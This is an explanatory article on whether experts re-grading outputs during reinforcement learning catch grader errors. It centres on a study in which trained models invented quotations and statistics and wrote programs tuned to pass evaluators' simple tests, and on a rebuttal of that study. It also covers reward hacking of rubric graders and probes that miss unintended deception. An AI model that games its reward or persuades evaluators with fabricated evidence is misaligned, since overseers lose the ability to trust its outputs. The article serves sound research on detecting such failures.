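# Whether experts who re-grade AI outputs are misled by reinforcement learning

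## Why are experts asked to re-grade a model's outputs during training?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to produce more of what scored well. In mathematics and programming, software can do the scoring by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running the program. Medical advice and legal memos can't be checked this way, and training produces too many outputs for specialists to read them all. The medical training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) took 300 steps, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question, or roughly 154,000 answers per run.

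So developers use an automatic grader, usually another language model, to score the answers, and use experts to check the grader. In expert re-grading, the experts score a sample of the answers that the grader has already scored, and the developers look at how often the two agree.

### How a grader turns an answer into a reward

The model being trained is called the policy. The grader often scores the policy's answers using a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example from their medical training set. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is far too acidic), with a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents per litre. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours?

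A standard formula multiplies the deficit by body weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. A language model wrote the full rubric of seven criteria from the reference answer, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the policy applies the formula correctly, explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and then recommends 400 mEq.

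| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | no | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Total | 14 | | 9 |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria, which here is 9/14, or about 0.64. An answer that applies the formula but recommends the whole 780 mEq at once, with no explanation, gets 5/14, or about 0.36. Some rubrics also subtract points. One in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), for a question about reinforcement learning, deducts seven points for confusing the roles of environment and reward.

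Gunjal and colleagues had their policy write 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average and makes the better-than-average answers more likely. So if the other 15 answers all scored 0.36, training reinforces the one that scored 0.64, including its wrong dose. The slightly altered policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

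### Why a grader needs testing again as the policy changes

A grader may do well when developers test it before training starts, but that test only measures its accuracy on the untrained model's answers, which training is meant to change.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, they compared several candidate graders with a panel of three stronger language models. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two graders they went on to use, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria. Every 25 steps during training, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly begun to earn credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share (weighted by the rubric) rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. It cannot be compared directly with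 the 82.9%, because it covers only newly credited criteria. But the grader was the same model throughout, so the rise reflects a change in the outputs it was grading.

The share for a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did not climb like this but stayed between 15% and 21%. Drift is a risk, and its size depends on the grader. It can also come early. In a repeat of the medical runs, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a measure of appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so a developer who waited until the end of the run would have found out 250 steps late. A language model, not a clinician, scored appropriateness using physician-written criteria kept out of training.

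Re-grading therefore has to use on-policy outputs, meaning outputs from the current policy. A developer saves a copy of the policy (a checkpoint), has it answer a sample of questions, and records the grader's scores. Experts then grade the same answers without seeing the grader's scores or knowing which checkpoint wrote the answers, since either could bias them toward the verdict they expect. The developer computes the agreement rate, the share of answers on which grader and expert give the same verdict, and repeats the process at later checkpoints.

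*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a check that comes close to this recipe. The paper's three researchers rated 150 responses from 11 models for harmfulness, without seeing the model, the training step or the automatic judge's score. Agreement between the judge and the humans was 0.786 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, and agreement among the humans was 0.807. The raters were checking their own judge and were not outside specialists. Other teams have yet to run such a check. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, acknowledges having no independent measurements of human agreement. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts, but used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo rather than from the policies they had trained.

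It also matters whether the experts use the grader's rubric. Filling in the same rubric tests whether the grader applied it properly, while judging the answer as a whole tests the rubric too. The two methods can give very different results. In the medical run with the stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges of the same class without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. A rubric lists what an answer should contain, but it is much harder to list everything that could make an answer bloated, misleading or false.

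### Correctness, verdict and reward

Three quantities are in play here, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

True correctness is whether the answer is right, for example whether this dose is safe for this man. The human verdict is what a particular expert concludes after a particular amount of reading. The training reward is the number the grader gives, and it is the only one of the three that acts on the policy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, write these as R\*, R^human and R^train. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgements directly. With a rubric, the reward depends on human judgement indirectly, through a reference answer and a list of criteria, but the same three quantities apply.

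Re-grading compares the training reward with an expert's verdict. An agreement rate of 90% means that the expert and the grader reached the same verdict on nine answers in ten, but it doesn't measure how many of those verdicts were correct.

The distinction between a competent reader's verdict and the truth matters mainly in hard fields, where the two can differ and the truth is difficult to establish. Wen and colleagues describe true correctness as something that untimed experts, often several together, typically establish. That is a sensible stand-in, but it is still a human verdict, though a more careful one. Physicians sometimes disagree with each other, and when two groups differ on a yes-or-no criterion that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared groups of 90 and 45 physicians on 82,500 matched rubric decisions and found agreement that was substantial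 but uneven. They often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left out an emergency threshold or a limit on medication.

### False positives and false negatives

An evaluator, human or automatic, can err in two directions. Here are invented counts for a grader that has judged 200 answers:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 108 | 12 | 120 |
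| Wrong answers | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The grader accepted 24 of the 80 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 30%, and rejected 12 of the 120 correct answers, a false negative rate of 10%. The denominator in published figures is worth checking. Mahmoud and colleagues divide false positives by all judgements, which here would give 12% instead of 30%.

The rows of this table depend on whether each answer is actually correct. A developer who re-grades has only the experts' verdicts to judge that by, so a wrong answer that both the grader and the expert accept goes in the top left cell and counts as a success.

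The two errors have very different effects on training. A false negative withholds reward from a good answer, which slows learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) treats this as a serious loss of signal in mathematics, where rigid checkers often reject valid answers. A false positive rewards a wrong answer. Suppose the grader carelessly marks the dose in the 400 mEq answer as correct. The answer then gets 14/14, the same reward as a correct answer, and training makes that kind of answer more common. If the mistake is systematic, the next round contains more such answers, all with full reward. The policy doesn't need to see how the grader works for this to happen; as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out, repeated reward is enough.

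A false positive rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date. In some experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic errors drove the rate close to 1, so the grader accepted nearly every wrong answer the policy still gave. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds that a flaw can have this effect only if the policy is able to produce whatever triggers it. For example, a grader that accepts any answer in Latin does no harm if the policy never writes Latin.

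Flaws in the reward that training can reach seem to be common enough, and they are often easier to exploit than the task is to learn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the rubric reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about the size of the change from a harmless paraphrase. In policies later trained against this reward, the rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One of these policies replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in verbose text. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a similar split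 on problems with known answers, where one grader's acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91 with no detectable gain in accuracy.

### How an expert's verdict can fail

Experts re-grade outputs to catch these answers. They might still accept a wrong one for several reasons, which differ enough to need separate names.

One is lack of knowledge. A physician who rarely treats acid-base disorders may not know that 400 mEq is too much to start with, and won't learn it by rereading.

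Reviewers can also miss errors because they lack time or information. A physician who would catch a mistake given an hour may have only five minutes and not redo the calculation. In other cases, the answer depends on a laboratory value or a source that the reviewer cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) theoretically analyzes evaluators who see only part of what happened, and shows that training on their feedback can produce "deceptive inflation", in which the policy makes its results look better than they are.

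The remaining cause is presentation. The physician has the knowledge and time to spot the error, but approves the answer anyway because it is fluent, well organised and shows its working up to the point where it goes wrong. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive, flattering or long.

In practice these problems overlap, since a hurried reader relies more on presentation, but they need different remedies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes carelessness and missing information as tractable. It classes the difficulty of judging very hard tasks as fundamental, along with the fact that people can be misled, especially by a policy that training is optimising.

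That last point is open to dispute. The policy gets its reward from the grader and usually none from the experts who re-grade its outputs. Wen and colleagues themselves note that this makes people harder to exploit than the grader, because the policy's tricks must also work on readers it never trained against. Many probably do not. An answer that merely claims to meet the rubric, a habit that *OPD Before RL* (2026) observed growing during training, may fool a language model but irritate a physician. If most tricks are like this, experts will reject answers that the grader wrongly accepted, and the drop in agreement will reveal the grader's errors.

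The worry is about tricks that fool both the grader and the experts. Graders learn from human writing and judgements, so they may share some human weaknesses. In one experiment, human evaluators made errors at a higher rate after RLHF, but they were not specialists grading work in their own field. The question is whether training against a grader makes such specialists wrong more often, and how a developer who sees only their verdicts could find out.

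## What did the first experiment on misled evaluators find?

Wen and colleagues tested whether tricks that earn reward from an automatic grader also work on people who had no part in the training. They trained two language models with RLHF, one to answer reading questions and one to write programs, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. People approved more of the trained models' outputs, though hardly any more of them were correct, and accepted many more of the wrong ones.

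The paper calls this "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry, meaning that a model becomes more convincing when it is wrong although nobody trained it to mislead. Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose. Sharma and colleagues (2023) told a model to deceive the people in their human study, and Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", models that write subtly insecure code when a trigger appears in the prompt. These experiments left open the possibility that models mislead people only when somebody makes them do it.

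Wen and colleagues thought it could also happen by accident, through weaknesses that graders share with people, such as susceptibility to rhetoric. Nobody had properly tested whether the rhetoric a policy learns by trial and error against such a grader also sways human readers.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The experiment needed tasks with known answers so that the researchers could tell misled evaluators from correct ones. The reading questions came from the dataset introduced in *QuALITY* (2021), which asks about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Of the four options in each original question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and write an argument for its choice.

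The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests (34 on average).

Wen and colleagues used two small models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first had each model imitate good examples (531 answers with arguments for reading, and solutions to 2,148 programming problems) to get the "initial model". They then ran reinforcement learning on 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems to get the "trained model".

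The researchers tried two rewards for the reading task, one task-specific and one general. The task-specific reward was a model trained to predict how people judged answers and arguments on this kind of question. Humans wrote some of those arguments and GPT-4 wrote the others, and the judges had no time limit. The general reward came from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see two models' replies and say which is better. Developers of well-known models use data from this site, so it is hard to argue that the general reward was designed to fail.

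There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues built an imitation of one. In a pilot, they found that their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. They therefore based the reward on only the two simplest official tests for each problem, meaning the two that the initial model's programs passed most often. A program that passed both got a reward of 1, and any other got 0. A typical problem had 34 tests, so a program could fail 32 of them and still get a reward of 1.

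### The evaluators and their working conditions

Wen and colleagues describe their evaluators as experts, though their expertise was fairly modest. For the reading task, they hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each judged ten practice arguments. The researchers then dropped people whose accuracy was too low, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering who had experience with Python, and kept ten, dropping those who were careless or whose written reasons looked like ChatGPT's. This screening should have made the effect harder to find, since it removed the most gullible people before the experiment began.

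Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could write tests to run on it. The interface blocked copying so nobody could paste the program into a chatbot. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which model had produced an output.

Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Programmers also gave their confidence, and their pay depended on it:

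| Verdict on the program | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Evaluators therefore had a reason to look for the right answer, but also to overstate their confidence, because guessing at random with 100% confidence earned $5 on average, while answering "unsure" earned $2. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities. In both tasks, they counted confidence above 50% in the model's output as approval and everything else, including "unsure", as rejection.

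### What changed after training

The evaluators received each model's outputs on 250 questions. The figures below compare the initial and trained models, with changes in percentage points.

| Set-up | Approval | Correctness | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | almost unchanged | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | −1.8 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
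| Programming, two-test reward | +14.3 | almost unchanged | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The error rate is the share of all outputs that evaluators misjudged in either direction. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that all three training runs had worked.

In the programming row, approval rose by 14.3 points and evaluators' errors by 14.4, while correctness hardly changed, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, errors rose much more than approval did, which means that evaluators also rejected more of the correct answers. Greater trust alone therefore doesn't explain the rise in errors. The error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than flipping a coin, though it had been close to 50% to start with.

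Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rates only on questions that both models got wrong. This makes the comparison fair. Otherwise, the trained model might look more misleading merely because the questions it still failed were ones where mistakes are harder to see. But the restriction also means that 65.1% is not an estimate of how often evaluators would accept the trained model's wrong answers overall.

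It also shrinks the sample. The researchers drew 200 of the 250 questions from those where the two models were both right or both wrong, and balanced the two groups, so each false positive rate should rest on roughly 100 questions. In the other 50, only one model was right, and the researchers reweighted the whole sample to calculate approval, correctness and error rates. With one verdict per question, a rate measured on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Rises of 18 to 24 points are hard to attribute to luck, but the difference between 18 and 24 is too small to rely on.

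After the AI's training, the readers also marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence, while the programmers mostly moved to 75%. Wen and colleagues guess that programmers know how hard it is to be certain that a program has no bugs. Their caution is interesting given the pay scheme.

### Could something else explain the rise in errors?

Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models to check whether a few unusually gullible people had produced the result. The error rate rose for 71% of the readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and 90% of the programmers (nine of ten students). Paired t-tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce an average rise this large, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The two reading results are solid, but the programming result is only just below the conventional threshold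 of 0.05, as one might expect with ten people.

Evaluators did worse on the trained model's outputs, but not because they got tired or lazy. Readers used their full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

The most informative check was a control in which Wen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the same kinds of model but rewarded only true correctness. In reading, this meant picking the right option, and in programming, passing every official test. If reinforcement learning in general made outputs more misleading, the effect should have appeared here too. Evaluators judged outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, which also shows that the training code could improve the models. Approval rose only slightly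 or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards.

In the control, the reading model was trained on the truth but got no reward for explaining itself well, so its arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". It became right more often, but people didn't believe it much more, so approval doesn't show whether training worked. In programming, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. The control is decent evidence that the flawed rewards caused the effect.

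### How wrong answers persuaded readers

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' written reasons to find out what had convinced them. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the initial model was bad at it.

In one story, a doctor examines an alien called Parks and notices nothing unusual, and the models had to choose between two explanations. The correct one is that Parks's species has almost the same anatomy as humans, but both the initial model and the trained model chose the other, that his disguise was too good. The initial model backed this up with a garbled quotation, and the evaluator rejected the answer because the evidence didn't support it. The trained model invented a quotation in which the doctor pats Parks on the back and pronounces him a fine, healthy human being. The evaluator approved this answer, writing that the evidence directly stated how good the disguise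 was. But the quotation fits the correct answer just as well, since a doctor would say the same of someone whose body really was like a human's.

Statistics had a similar effect. On a question about the economics of open-access (free-to-read) journals, the initial model gave vague reasoning about publishers' budgets. The trained model cited researchers by name and gave sums in billions of dollars, which Wen and colleagues class as fabricated. The evaluator mentioned the statistics when explaining why they agreed.

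Real quotations can mislead too. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in another story, are robots or aliens. The trained model wrongly answered that they are aliens and quoted their claim to have come from beyond the stars. An evaluator who looks for support in the passage will find some, but may not have time in three minutes to find the part of the story that shows why the claim is misleading.

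The trained model also contradicted itself less. One question asked whether the robots in a story feel protective or neutral towards humans, and both models wrongly answered neutral. The initial model then mentioned that the robots were programmed to be kind and helpful, and the evaluator pointed out that this isn't neutral. The trained model left out this clue to the mistake and quoted only a passage about how regular, predictable and obedient the machines were. The evaluator found its argument relevant and logical.

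Sometimes the trained model's reasoning was fluent but faulty. One question asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones. The right answer is that hybrid journals keep some articles behind a paywall. The trained model argued instead that hybrid journals follow "green" practices because authors can pay to make an article open, while full journals follow "gold" ones because authors can publish openly only by paying. This argument gives the two kinds of journal opposite labels for the same reason, that authors pay. The evaluator accepted the answer with 75% confidence, while correctly noting that they would need definitions of "green" and "gold" to be sure.

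Wen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't count how often each pattern occurred. The cases show how a reader can make a mistake, but not which kind of persuasion caused most of the errors.

### How wrong programs passed the evaluators' own tests

As one would expect, the programmers, who could run the programs they evaluated, made fewer errors than evaluators who could only read an argument. But they relied heavily on tests they wrote themselves, and the trained model had become good at producing programs that pass simple tests.

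One problem was about a driver whose winter tyres last a fixed number of days. The trained model's program divides the number of days below zero by the number of days a set of tyres lasts and rounds up, regardless of when the cold days come. This can easily give the right number on a short, simple example, and the program passed all three of the evaluator's tests but only 44.7% of the official ones. The initial model's program wasn't much worse on the official tests, passing 34.2%, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

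The policy was rewarded only for passing the two easiest official tests for each training problem, but it also learned to pass the tests a student evaluator was likely to try in ten minutes, which were not part of the training. Wen and colleagues had predicted this transfer from grader to human. It happened here because the grader and the humans checked similar cases.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They contained fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and scored higher on cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of how many paths a program can take. In a problem about sums in a list of 1s and −1s, the initial model put its main logic in a separate function called "check", where evaluators could easily find the error. The trained model wrote a hard-to-follow mix of loops and conditions with no helper functions. The evaluators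 resorted to testing this program, and it passed every test they ran. They caught the error in the initial model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the errors in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

As another shortcut, evaluators looked first for lines likely to crash in unusual cases. For example, a program that looks up the next item in a list will crash if it is already at the last one. In a problem about a magician shuffling cups, the initial model made this mistake and evaluators spotted it straight away. The trained model's program had no such line. Evaluators wrote two tests, which it passed, and they accepted it although it was wrong. Here, removing the obvious mistakes mostly took away the signs that evaluators used to decide where to look, because other mistakes remained.

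### Why agreement would have approved the flawed reward

The most important numbers in the paper for a developer who re-grades outputs are three correlations for the programming task. Wen and colleagues calculated them to show that their two-test reward was a reasonable stand-in for human judgement. A correlation of 1 means two sets of verdicts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

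| Compared verdicts on programs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One human evaluator with another | 0.63 |
| Two-test reward with human evaluators | 0.59 |
| True correctness with human evaluators | 0.49 |

People often approve an automatic grader if it agrees with humans about as well as humans agree with each other. The two-test reward nearly meets this standard, with agreement of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between humans. It would probably have passed a check against these humans, but training on it produced programs that were no more correct and much more misleading.

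The result in the bottom row is worse. If a developer had used these evaluators to choose between the two-test reward and the complete set of official tests as graders, the developer would have chosen the two-test reward, even though the experiment defines true correctness as passing the complete set.

The harmfulness check in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* made the same comparison and also found that the two figures were close. Nothing suggests that its judge was flawed in this way, and harmfulness may well be easier for people to recognise than a bug. But the comparison can't detect mistakes that a judge and its evaluators share. Wen and colleagues could see such mistakes only because they chose tasks with known answers.

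The high correlation may not generalise, because Wen and colleagues aimed for it by designing the reward to copy how these particular students checked programs. Most graders don't copy their reviewers so closely, and a grader whose mistakes differ from its reviewers' would be easier to catch. Wen and colleagues also give only one correlation for each pair, which doesn't show whether the reward and the evaluators agreed more or less during training.

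### A detector that worked on sleeper agents and failed here

A tool that looks inside the model might catch errors that people miss. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) had built a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activations, to catch sleeper agents. They gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" and then with "no", and took the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction. To test an output, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction. The probe separated the sleeper agents' bad outputs from good ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

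Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their trained programming model. They added a small neural network to improve the probe, searched over its settings and reported the best result. The probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

The researchers conclude that deliberately planted deception is a poor test of methods meant to catch unintended deception. A natural explanation is that a probe can detect a sleeper agent's distinct mode for writing bad code, while a model that has drifted towards writing plausible programs may have no internal feature that separates its wrong programs from its right ones. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it tested one family of probes on one small model, and a different method might have done better. The experiment does mean that a good result on sleeper agents gives a developer little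 reassurance about ordinary training.

### Hurried judges against careful ones

The evaluators were competent, but they were not specialists working in their own field. Reading a science-fiction story takes attention more than professional knowledge, and ten students who know some Python have far less expertise than engineers who review code for a living. Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not vary the evaluators' ability, and they say the results might change with more or less capable people. They also did not test longer time limits, other kinds of task, or feedback more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong. A specialist might have noticed that the tyre program ignores the order of the days, but might also have missed it with twenty more programs to review.

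The correct answers for the reading task also came from people. In *QuALITY*, several people answered each question with no time limit, and their majority vote decided the correct option. They could earn a bonus for agreeing with the majority. The dataset leaves out questions that most of them found ambiguous or unanswerable. These labels are good, but the reading experiment therefore compares one hurried person with a group of careful ones. Reading the passage alone takes about fifteen minutes at an ordinary speed, and evaluators had three minutes for the whole task, which was enough to search for a quotation but hardly enough to get to know the story.

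The time limit can't by itself explain why errors increased, since it was the same for both models. But it may well explain why the readers were so open to persuasion. Someone who hasn't read the story has to rely on the argument, and training had made the arguments more persuasive. The experiment therefore doesn't separate two of the causes of wrong verdicts described earlier, lack of time and misleading presentation, or show how much of the increase in errors would have remained if the readers had read the story.

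The programming result is less open to this objection because the official tests, rather than a more careful reader's opinion, determined whether a program was correct. However, it has the fewest evaluators and the weakest p-value.

The training set-up is also disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the code made misleading behaviour much more likely than it would be in ordinary RLHF.

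## Does that experiment hold up?

Fluri began the work in 2024 as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, originally planning to reuse the experiment's code to study what happens when the feedback comes from an AI instead of people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published their doubts about the experiment as a forum post in December 2025 and presented them at ICLR 2026, a year after the conference had published the original paper.

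They first re-ran the reading task with the general reward and reproduced the published pattern, in which the reward rose during training while correctness fell slightly. But their retrained policy gave the same letter as its answer to about 98% of questions. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the starting model they released already picked B for 88.5% of questions.

A policy that has read the story should not favour either letter. One that always picks B will be right about half the time if the correct answers are split evenly. The original reading model was right about 52% of the time before this training and 50% after it, so it may hardly have been doing the task. This is somewhat uncertain because the 98% comes from the retrained policies, not the exact models that people judged. The original paper prints trained-model answers that include both As and Bs, though these could come from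 two models trained with different rewards.

### Why the flaws rewarded bluffing

The training code gave the policy only the first 482 tokens (about 360 words) of each story, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but that is 8.5 times the limit the code set.

Chandna and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o the full and cut versions of the stories and asked whether the cut version still had enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o answered yes for only 11.4% of the training questions and 13.6% of the validation questions, which are kept apart from training. GPT-4o can be wrong, but with the full story it chose the correct answer for 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions.

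A policy that made perfect use of these openings and guessed everywhere else would be right on about 56% of the training questions (11.4% from reading, plus half of the other 88.6%). It could score higher, because guesses can beat 50% when one option sounds more plausible, but correctness had little room to rise.

The reward models had even less information, since both received the question, the two options and the policy's answer and argument, but no part of the story. A grader with the story can check whether the doctor in the invented quotation ever pronounces the alien Parks a fine, healthy human being. Without the story, an invented line looks just like a real one, so the policy isn't penalized for making it up and gains reward if it makes the argument more convincing. Wen and colleagues had also trained the task-specific reward model without the stories, so it could learn what arguments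 for correct answers tend to sound like but couldn't compare them with the text.

Each flaw makes the other worse. A policy that can't find the answer might still learn to express uncertainty if the grader punished confident mistakes. This grader couldn't recognise those mistakes, so training could improve almost nothing except persuasiveness.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option, and its correctness did rise. If that run used the same cut stories, the model could still learn something from them, and the grader's ignorance probably did more harm than the cuts.

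The flaws in the programming task are milder. The experiment's code cut prompts off at 384 tokens, and Chandna and colleagues' detailed analysis found that roughly 30% of the problem descriptions were longer than that (about 35% in their summary). When the end of a problem is cut off, the model's program may miss a condition that the harder tests check, yet still pass the two easy tests that determined the reward. Programs also had to fit into 384 tokens, which favours dense code over code with separate helper functions and might partly explain why the trained model's programs were so hard to read.

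But most problems were not cut off, and the programming reward contained information about correctness, since a correct program would pass both tests. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the token limits accounted for most of the effect in programming. They didn't retrain the programming model to check. They only tested the released starting model, which solved 35% of the problems, about the same share as in the original paper.

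### What happened when the model could read the stories

For their corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a slightly larger model that can take in 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering instead of choosing an answer and then defending it, and they instructed the reward model to give low scores to wrong answers.

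Reward and correctness now rose together. Correctness went from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer stuck to one letter. The training curve shows a larger increase, from 36% to 70%, but some of that probably came from the policy learning to finish its reasoning before it ran out of tokens. A model of about the same size could therefore learn the task from this kind of reward when the story was available to read.

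One of the changes did more than fix a bug, because it added a safeguard against invented quotations that was missing from the original general reward. The new prompts describe a system that compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. Chandna and colleagues adapted this from a study of AI debate by Khan and colleagues (2024), which also supplied the human judgements for the task-specific reward. The corrected run therefore tests a better-informed grader with an extra safeguard, and some of the improvement may be due to the safeguard.

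### Did missing context cause the problem?

To find out how much the stories mattered, Chandna and colleagues ran another version with the new model and prompts, but with the stories cut and hidden as before.

| Run | Model | Story | Prompts | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, re-run | Llama 2 | cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | original | fell slightly |
| Corrected | Llama 3.1 | complete for both | new | 49% to 72% |
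| Context removed again | Llama 3.1 | cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | new | stayed close to chance |

If the missing context had been enough to cause the reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises while correctness falls, the hacking should have come back in the last run, but it didn't. The policy learned little, so it clearly needed the story to do the task, but its correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new prompts must have made the difference.

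Chandna and colleagues didn't test these two changes separately. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a tight academic budget. The quotation checker is one possible explanation, if it stayed on in this run, because it would expose made-up evidence even to a reward model without access to the story.

This result contradicts the sentence in their summary that attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing context. They make a better argument elsewhere, which is that the original finding looks fragile whichever change removed the effect. If a newer model was enough, the effect may not generalise across models, and if somewhat more realistic prompts were enough, it may not survive in realistic training.

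The rerun's definition of reward hacking is also too narrow, because it excludes the behavior Wen and colleagues warned about, in which a policy's arguments become more persuasive while its correctness stays flat. In the original experiment, correctness hardly moved, and the main evidence of a problem was that people made more mistakes.

Only human evaluators could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They argue that a policy generally has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people with similar weaknesses. That is reasonable, but a policy can become both right more often and more convincing when it is wrong.

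Suppose the corrected training had raised the false positive rate as much as the original training did, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Out of 100 answers, evaluators would accept about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and about 20 of the 28 wrong ones after it. Fewer errors would get through, so the training would have been worthwhile, but an expert would find each remaining error harder to catch. The rerun can't show whether anything like this happened.

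The experiment also covers only one of the three set-ups. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward to have the same problem, since that reward model wasn't given the stories either, but they haven't tested this.

### How the original researchers replied

Wen and colleagues answered in a statement in the forum version of the post. They say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because the trained models were "model organisms", models built to exhibit a failure so that researchers can study it. But they never told the models to deceive people, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, a hackable reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, because ordinary rewards such as models of human preferences are hackable too.

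They also defend the set-up as realistic, saying that cutting inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies may not be able to afford long inputs, although the leading laboratories probably can. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person who has too little time to check a long article.

This last point has some merit, since a reward that imitates hurried people will pick up their habits. Giving a reward model the passage also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often give only a small share of their attention to the context. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar problem with references, where people have to check an answer to tell whether it is sourced or only looks sourced, and training on human preferences skips this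 laborious step.

But the explanation doesn't fit the details of the experiment very well. People with no time limit made the judgements behind the task-specific reward. They couldn't see the full story, but they had a tool that verified quotations, and some of them heard a debate between two sides. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes, but they had the passage on the screen. The reward model had less information than either group.

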